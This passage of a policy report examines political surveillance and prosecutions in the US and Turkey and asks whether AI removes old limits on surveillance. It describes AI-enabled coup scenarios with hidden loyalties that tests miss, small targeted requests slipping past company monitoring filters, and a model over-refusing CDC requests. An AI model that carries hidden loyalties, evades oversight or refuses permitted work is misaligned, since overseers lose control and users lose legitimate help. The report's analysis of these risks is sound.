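After Trump returned to office, he publicly demanded prosecutions. In September 2025 he complained in a post to his attorney general, Pam Bondi, that nobody had charged Comey, Schiff or Letitia James, the New York attorney general who had won a civil fraud case against him. Five days later a grand jury indicted Comey for allegedly lying to Congress, and in October another indicted James for alleged bank fraud. Both denied the charges. In November a judge dismissed both cases because the government had unlawfully appointed the prosecutor who brought them, and the Justice Department appealed. In December two grand juries refused to re-indict James.

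The case against James began with a government file. Bill Pulte, whom Trump had appointed to run the agency that supervises the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, referred James, Schiff and Swalwell to the Justice Department over statements in their mortgage papers. Pulte said he was pursuing mortgage fraud wherever he found it. Ken Paxton, the Republican attorney general of Texas, had reportedly also named several houses as his main home in such papers, but Pulte announced no referral of him at the time. Such a comparison can reveal selective prosecution, though proving it takes more than one pair of cases.

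Investigations can also target an opposition party's fundraising. In April 2025 Trump ordered the attorney general to investigate illegal donations through online fundraising platforms. His memorandum named ActBlue, which most Democratic campaigns use, but not WinRed, its Republican equivalent. The White House cited evidence from Republicans in Congress that ActBlue had loosened its checks against fraud. Such an investigation may entitle the government to records of millions of small donors, one of the few lists that a party normally has to itself. No evidence has emerged that investigators gave donor records to the Republican Party.

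### Turkey's case against Ekrem İmamoğlu

In Turkey, the challenger is the one facing an accusation about data. Ekrem İmamoğlu of the Republican People's Party (CHP) was elected mayor of Istanbul in 2019, won the rerun by a larger margin after the authorities annulled the result, and was re-elected in 2024. Many polls showed him beating President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, who has led the country since 2003.

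On 18 March 2025 Istanbul University cancelled Ekrem İmamoğlu's degree, which he legally needs to run for president. Police detained him the next day. On 23 March a court jailed him pending trial for corruption, and the interior ministry suspended him as mayor. His party, the CHP, held its primary that day with İmamoğlu as the only candidate, and said that some 15 million people had voted. In November prosecutors indicted him and about 400 others. They described him as the head of a criminal organisation that had taken bribes and rigged tenders, and sought a total sentence of more than 2,000 years for him.

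In October 2025 a court also ordered the arrest of İmamoğlu, his campaign manager, Necati Özkan, and Merdan Yanardağ, the editor of an opposition television channel, on suspicion of spying. Prosecutors allege that the municipality passed Istanbul residents' personal data abroad, partly to obtain foreign money for İmamoğlu's presidential campaign. Their case depends on his associates' contacts with Hüseyin Gün, a businessman whom police arrested that summer for alleged links to foreign intelligence services. İmamoğlu, Özkan and Yanardağ deny the charge, and İmamoğlu calls it slander. Political espionage carries 15 to 20 years in prison.

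The main corruption trial opened in March 2026 with İmamoğlu still in custody. The government says Turkey's courts are independent and that the investigation exposed real corruption in the city. The CHP calls the whole affair a coup against the next president.

The allegation about data is not absurd. Istanbul has about 16 million people, and the city's app holds details of millions of them. A mayor who gave those details to his own campaign would gain a data advantage over every rival, including the president's party. Opposition-run cities and states hold files too, and somebody ought to investigate if they misuse them. But a prosecution can only reassure voters if the same prosecutors would also investigate the ruling party over misuse of the central government's much larger files, and their record gives little reason to expect that.

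The timing is also hard to reconcile with a simple search for spies. The loss of his degree already kept İmamoğlu off the ballot, so the government did not need the espionage charge for that. The charge could lengthen his sentence, suggests treason, and lets investigators seize the phones and documents of the people who ran his campaigns. It is unknown whether any of that material has reached Erdoğan's party.

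### What the checks stopped, and when

Some of the safeguards in these cases worked before a vote, and others only explained afterwards what had happened.

| Government action | Check | When it took effect |
|---|---|---|
| Demands for voter rolls | States refused, and judges dismissed the suits | Before the 2026 midterms |
| Use of rolls that states had volunteered | Court ruling against the policy | 25 days before the midterms, after agencies had shared data |
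| Challenge to California ballots | Federal courts | The day before the vote |
| Surveillance of Page | Inspector general | Three years after the 2016 election |
| Collection of lawmakers' phone records in 2023 | Senate committee chairman | Eleven months after the 2024 election |
| Arrest of İmamoğlu | None has freed him | – |

The difference in timing comes mostly from who holds the records. The department had to ask the states for the voter rolls, so officials who might object knew about the request at once and could refuse while a court considered it. Phone companies held Page's and the lawmakers' records, had no particular reason to resist, and were under orders to keep quiet. Like spyware, a subpoena hidden from its target keeps anyone who would object from finding out in time.

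Decentralised records protect people only where officials are willing to withhold them. A party that controls both the federal government and a state can get that state's file by asking for it, as the 16 volunteers show. The protection is strongest in states run by the other party, and elsewhere it depends on the independence of individual officials. Turkey has no equivalent protection because a national agency keeps the electoral register. Local government still helped the opposition there. Istanbul's elected council chose another CHP member as acting mayor, which kept Erdoğan's government from taking over the city's files and budget, though the council couldn't free the candidate.

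Court rulings also have effect only if governments obey them. In 2023 Turkey's Constitutional Court twice ruled that Can Atalay, a jailed opposition lawyer who had been elected to parliament, should be freed. Another high court refused to comply, and parliament removed him in January 2024. American officials have so far mostly obeyed the orders about voter records, though the judges' remarks about honesty suggest that they expect to have to check compliance.

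Inspectors general can read files that no outsider sees, but they investigate after the event, and a president can dismiss them. Trump dismissed about 17 in January 2025. Horowitz kept his post but moved to another agency that summer. It is uncertain whether anyone in his position would now publish a report as damaging to the administration in office.

Advance notice would give the other checks more time. After Grassley's disclosures, Congress passed a provision requiring phone companies to tell senators when investigators seek their records. The provision also let senators sue for $500,000 or more for past violations, and after an outcry over the money the House voted 426 to 0 to repeal the provision. Notice is also an issue in the government's next project, lists of eligible citizens in each state drawn up from federal data. *Trump administration still pursuing federal voter lists for 2028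 election* (Knutson, 2026) reports that Homeland Security planned to send out the lists by 4 September 2026 but missed that date. It also reports that on 2 December the Justice Department told a court that no such list yet existed. The judge, Paula Xinis, has ordered the government to give 30 days' notice before it publishes any.

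## Whether AI removes the old limits on surveillance

Many of the checks in the American cases worked because a person who might object had to handle the request. Several researchers and AI executives expect artificial intelligence to remove that person from the process. They argue that the need for huge numbers of people to watch, read and enforce once limited government surveillance, and that AI can do much of this work cheaply. A ruling party could use the results against its rivals and their organisers while employing fewer officials who might refuse an order or leak it. This would make the party harder to vote out.

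### The cost of reading a million people's messages

East Germany came closer than most states to watching everyone, and it needed an enormous staff. The Stasi had 85,000 employees and 142,000 informers for about 16.5 million people, one employee for every 194 inhabitants and one informer for every 116. The United States would need about 1.75 million employees and 2.9 million informers to match those ratios.

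Suppose a government already has people's messages and each person writes 600 words a day. Someone who reads 240 words a minute for seven hours a day gets through about 100,000 words, so reading a million people's messages would take 6,000 readers working every day of the year. If readers had weekends and holidays off, the government would need about 10,000 of them. At $40,000 each, they would cost $400 million a year.

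Language models process text in tokens, which are fragments of words, and three words make about four tokens. Reading the same messages takes 800 million tokens a day, and writing a short note on each person takes another 100 million. The table uses typical list prices from around the end of 2025, when a small model cost 10 cents per million tokens read and 40 cents per million written, and one of the best models cost $5 and $25.

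| People watched | Human readers needed | Readers' cost per year | Small model's cost per year | Top model's cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 3 | $120,000 | $13 | $700 |
| 50,000 | 500 | $20 million | $2,200 | $120,000 |
| 1 million | 10,000 | $400 million | $44,000 | $2.4 million |
| 50 million | 500,000 | $20 billion | $2.2 million | $120 million |

Even if prices were ten times higher, the top model would still be far cheaper than human readers. But almost any government could always afford to read the messages of 300 leading politicians, judges and journalists, the people against whom blackmail and prosecution work best. A determined security service could also have found 500 readers for 50,000 known activists. No government could afford to read everybody's messages to find organisers it had never heard of. The main change is that AI removes this limit, and it mostly affects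 how afraid organisers and voters are.

Errors don't make the system much more expensive. If a million people include 1,000 organisers, and the model finds 90 per cent of them but also wrongly flags 1 per cent of everybody else, it will flag 10,890 people, of whom 900 are organisers. Seven officers could spend an hour checking each name and finish within a year. A government that skipped these checks would harass about eleven bystanders for every organiser, which might frighten more people or anger them.

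The calculation leaves out the cost of getting the messages. To read messages from encrypted apps, a government needs spyware on each phone or the cooperation of the company that runs the app. Ordinary phone calls are much easier to intercept, and software that transcribes and summarises speech would let officials search interceptions as large as Venezuela's in 2021.

### Officials who refuse

In *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend*, a post on the blog Windows on Theory, the computer scientist Boaz Barak worries about a government AI workforce that is loyal to whoever trains or instructs the models and "will not leak, whistleblow, or disobey an illegal order". Barak works on safety at OpenAI but wrote the post in a personal capacity. In his example, a tax agency replaces its staff with AI, and its leaders then order audits of their political enemies. Each AI auditor might do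 its work honestly, with no evidence that the leaders chose the taxpayer for political reasons.

Johnnie Walters could tell what Nixon's White House wanted in 1972 because John Dean handed him several hundred names of people who worked for or gave money to one candidate. If an AI auditor received those names one at a time, each audit would look ordinary. Someone would have to compare the whole list of audits with a list of donors to find the pattern. Barak points out that AI can expand oversight as well as surveillance, and a second AI system could make this comparison in minutes, but the government would have to let an independent body run it.

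An illegal operation is more likely to stay secret if fewer officials know about it. As a rough calculation, suppose each official who knows has a one in 1,000 chance of exposing it in any year. The operation then has a 2 per cent chance of staying secret for a four-year term if 1,000 officials know, and a 92 per cent chance if 20 do. However, people who run an automated system usually see more of it than a clerk in an old-fashioned agency did, as Edward Snowden showed when he copied files on the mass surveillance programmes of the US National Security Agency (NSA) in 2013. If each of the 20 is ten times as likely to expose the operation, the chance that it stays secret falls to 45 per cent.

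Automation could also make a ruling party less dependent on its officers as an election approaches. Officers who fear a trial after a defeat may stop helping once the polls turn, but software would keep running. Someone still has to give it the rival's name and pass the result to the party, though, and that person can go to prison.

### Forecasts of permanent rule

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, published an essay called "The Adolescence of Technology" in January 2026. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*, he identifies four technologies that autocracies could use to oppress their citizens: AI mass surveillance, swarms of fully autonomous weapons, propaganda tailored to each person over years, and strategic advice from AI. He thinks democracies should use AI for defence in every way "except those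 which would make us more like our autocratic adversaries". His main worry about autonomous weapons is that too few people would have their "fingers on the button". The Decoder also reports that some critics accuse Anthropic of stoking fear to limit competition, and that others point to its Pentagon contract and its partnership with Palantir, which helps the US immigration agency ICE track migrants.

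*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, develops the argument about loyal staff furthest. Even dictators need soldiers, civil servants and workers, which spreads some power through society. But an AI workforce could obey one person, either openly or through a hidden loyalty that tests had missed, and a few people could keep the most capable systems for themselves. In one scenario, a popular president puts AI throughout the executive branch, tells it to put presidential orders first and keeps only minimal legal checks. When officials resign in protest, the president replaces them with more AI, and the courts allow it.

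In "The Totalitarian Threat" (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan argues that past totalitarian regimes ended largely because new leaders relaxed their predecessors' rule, and he worries that technology could make future regimes last longer. Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* (2022) that AI as capable as people could pursue a fixed set of aims for an extremely long time, because software can be copied exactly and doesn't age or retire. If they are right, a ruler's death would no longer be the opportunity for change that it has usually been.

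These forecasts depend on how capable AI has to be. Davidson and his co-authors say their scenarios need systems far beyond those of 2025, better than top human experts at tasks such as weapons development and cyberattacks. Barak thinks a politicised tax agency doesn't need such systems, and that models were already close to automating much of its work when he wrote in early 2026. He seems right about the tax agency, but an audit campaign is a way to harass opponents, and a party that has lost most voters needs far more than that to stay in office.

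When East Germany collapsed, the limit that mattered most was the government's need for police and soldiers willing to use force. On 9 October 1989, about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig. The Stasi had known that protesters would gather, and police and soldiers were waiting, but they did not attack. More readers or better files would have made little difference that night. Armed machines that always obeyed orders might have, which is why Forethought's argument depends so heavily on the military. Until such machines exist, a government that has lost public support still depends on armed people who can refuse orders.

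### What cheap reading cannot tell a government

Eddie Yang and Margaret Roberts, political scientists who study China, argue in "The Authoritarian Data Problem" (2023) that repression also limits how much a regime's AI can learn about people's views. As repression increases, more people hide what they think (preference falsification), which makes the data the AI learns from less accurate.

Suppose 40 per cent of a country opposes the government, but only one opponent in twenty dares to criticise it in writing. A model that reads every message perfectly will find that 2 per cent of people are critical. It would find the same 2 per cent if only 4 per cent opposed the government and half of them spoke up. The first government is in danger of losing an election and the second is very popular, but both would have the same data. More messages wouldn't help, because they don't show how many people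 are keeping quiet.

Yang and Roberts note that a regime can improve its AI with data from freer countries, where people write what they think. That might help a model recognise sarcasm or coded complaints, but it can't recover opinions nobody has written down. Records of where people go and whom they call are harder to falsify, so a government could still identify the organisers of a rally while badly misjudging the public. Similarly, friendly polls misled Orbán's party while somebody was following its rival's IT staff.

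Challengers can use AI too. If both parties have equally good chatbots, the persuasion experiments suggest that neither gains much from them. An opposition party that uses AI to draft leaflets, answer voters' questions and check tally sheets also needs fewer volunteers, so the government has fewer people to identify and intimidate. But challengers cannot lawfully intercept the government's messages, so AI widens the government's lead in surveillance even as it narrows the gap in campaigning.

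### What deployed systems have done

*From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) compares six systems already in use: Flock Safety's licence-plate readers in the United States; police vans with live facial recognition in Britain; Amsterdam's SlimmeCheck, which screens welfare applications; Israel's Lavender, which marks suspected militants as targets; the police platform IJOP in China's Xinjiang region; and Moscow's facial recognition system, Sfera. The paper traces each system from conception to current use, using procurement records, audits, press investigations and official statements.

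They had expected the features that enable authoritarian practices to differ sharply between democracies and autocracies, but found them in both, in different combinations. Governments used administrative data for law enforcement and political punishment, the law failed to deter misuse, and staff who were supposed to check the machine's output often didn't. A fragmented system could be as dangerous as a centralised one, because nobody was clearly responsible for it. This complicates the lesson of the American voter rolls, where scattered records protected people. Scattering records helps when each holder is able and willing to refuse to share them, and a police force that shares its camera data with thousands of others may be neither.

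The comparison is qualitative and relies on public documents, so it can't show how often such misuse happens. It also didn't measure whether any system kept a party in office. Of the six countries, Russia and China have no elections that the government could lose, and the systems in the other four mostly serve policing, welfare or war.

Evidence that AI replaces staff is mixed. The Chinese police forces studied in "AI-tocracy" hired fewer officers after buying facial recognition. But in Xinjiang, which has some of the most intensive digital surveillance anywhere, the government advertised about 100,000 security jobs in the year from August 2016, according to the researchers Adrian Zenz and James Leibold. It needed people to staff the checkpoints, visit those flagged by the computers and guard the camps.

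The public evidence on surveillance with language models comes mainly from laboratories. Barak cites work by Lermen and colleagues, who showed that models can identify who wrote anonymous text on a large scale. There is no public proof that a ruling party used a language model to read its opponents' messages in any of the elections from Hungary to Venezuela. Secrecy could partly explain this, and so could timing, because several of those elections took place before capable models were cheap.

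### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The question of who may use language models for surveillance reached American courts in March 2026. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the undisputed facts in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024, and in July 2025 the Defense Department signed an agreement with the company worth up to $200 million. Anthropic let these customers do things it forbade to others, such as analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations, but it always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

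In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. It argued that AI "fundamentally changes what is possible with surveillance on Americans" and that existing law did not anticipate this. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the department, exchanged drafts with Amodei for months. On 24 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the company that its concerns were understandable but that other suppliers had never raised them. He said no supplier would have a veto over the department and gave Anthropic three days to agree.

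Amodei refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth declared the company a risk to the military's supply chain, a label that lets the government exclude a supplier over dangers such as spying or sabotage, and barred defence contractors from doing any business with it. In the same week he had threatened to use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude without restrictions. Lin found that threat hard to reconcile with the idea that Claude was dangerous.

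Hegseth had used two laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts, and the courts disagreed. On 27 August Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its criticism and denied the company a fair hearing. She struck down one of the designations and blocked the government-wide ban and the order to contractors. She also said the department was free to choose another supplier.

On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas described the "deeply sobering prospect of overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" in the middle of an operation (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). The majority found it reasonable to treat a supplier that places such restrictions on its models as a risk, and rejected the claim of retaliation.

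Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October, and the court had not decided by mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to agree to a rehearing because it has overturned pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. For now, the Pentagon can keep Anthropic out of the contracts that the second law covers.

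The department has a serious argument about democracy as well as military risk. Voters can remove a president but not the head of an AI company, and a firm that can decide which lawful orders its software will follow has power that nobody elected it to hold. Anthropic replies that it was declining to sell a product for a particular use, as any supplier may, and that it had offered to help the department move to another supplier. This reply is stronger when a government can easily switch suppliers, as this one could. On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle to use their AI on classified networks "for lawful operational use", according to DefenseScoop's *DOD expands classified AI work with 8 companies excluding Anthropic* (2026).

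### OpenAI's contract

OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon on the day Trump banned Anthropic. It published much of the wording in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), and amended the agreement three days later after heavy criticism. The original text covered only "private information", which left out personal data bought from brokers, according to an Axios report cited by SiliconANGLE (2026).

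| | Anthropic's terms for defence customers | OpenAI's contract as amended |
|---|---|---|
| Surveillance at home | No mass surveillance of Americans | No intentional surveillance of Americans, "consistent with applicable laws", including with purchased data |
| Intelligence agencies | Allowed to use the model | The NSA and other military agencies need a new agreement |
| Can the company see how the model is used? | No | Yes, through its own cloud, automated filters and cleared staff |
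| Position in late 2026 | Excluded, with litigation continuing | In force |

OpenAI's terms are stronger on monitoring, and Anthropic's are simpler to interpret. The digital rights group EFF objects that the American government has long read "applicable law" loosely enough to permit mass surveillance, and that the government has fought to keep courts from ruling on it. Transformer's *OpenAI’s Pentagon red lines are a mirage* makes the same criticism. OpenAI replies that the contract refers to laws and policies as they stood when it signed, so a later government can't loosen the limits by changing them. That deals with future changes but not with loose readings of current law.

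The words "intentionally" and "deliberate" leave another gap. The FBI's 1968 tap on the South Vietnamese embassy had a foreign target, but it picked up a conversation with Anna Chennault, an American, three days before the presidential election. If an AI system searched today's foreign intercepts and found a conversation like hers, the government could say that it had not deliberately tracked an American.

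Another dispute is over how often the model may refuse requests. The Intercept sued for the signed contracts and received a document in which the Pentagon asks for a version of OpenAI's technology with "minimal refusal rates". *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reports that OpenAI calls this a rejected draft. A government lawyer confirmed that it was the final contract, then withdrew the confirmation a few hours later. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, welcomed the amended surveillance clause but said the world shouldn't have to rely on trust in AI labs or intelligence agencies, according to TechRadar's *The biggest losers in all of this are everyday people and civilians*.

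### What company limits can prevent

Anthropic's restrictions were only promises by the customer. Lin found that the company could not enforce them technically and could not directly see what the department did with Claude. Developers can also train a model to refuse requests. This requires no monitoring, but the model sometimes refuses legitimate requests too. In 2025 the ordinary commercial version of Claude turned down some from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem.

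Monitoring in the company's own cloud, as in OpenAI's contract, should work well against mass surveillance because, as Barak argues, even an imperfect filter can catch something done on a huge scale. If a filter catches one forbidden request in 100, an operation that makes 1,000 of them will almost certainly be caught, but an official who makes ten requests about a single opposition candidate has a 90 per cent chance of escaping notice. Company monitoring is therefore weakest against small, targeted surveillance, the kind that ruling parties have most often used on their rivals.

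The limits also apply only to the customers who signed them. Barak points out that OpenAI's contract does not cover the FBI, ICE or the Department of Homeland Security, the agencies involved in the dispute over voter rolls. Other governments can download models that developers publish for anyone to run. In February 2025 OpenAI closed accounts that had used ChatGPT to debug and promote a tool for reporting on protests in Western countries to the Chinese authorities. OpenAI's investigators thought the tool itself ran on Llama, a free model from Meta, so closing the accounts would not have disabled it. A government that wants to read a million people's messages doesn't need the best model, and at the small model's price it could do so for about what it pays one clerk.

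A company's refusal can still delay a government and alert the public. The Pentagon had to demand that Anthropic remove its restrictions, Anthropic publicly refused, and within days OpenAI tightened its own contract under pressure from critics and some of its staff. Davidson and his co-authors want governments to buy AI from several independent suppliers, so that no single company or official controls all of it. But having several suppliers also lets a government replace any that objects, as the Pentagon did. They also propose that government AI should not serve partisan interests. That rule would have to bind every supplier, which requires a law and a court willing to enforce it against the party in office.
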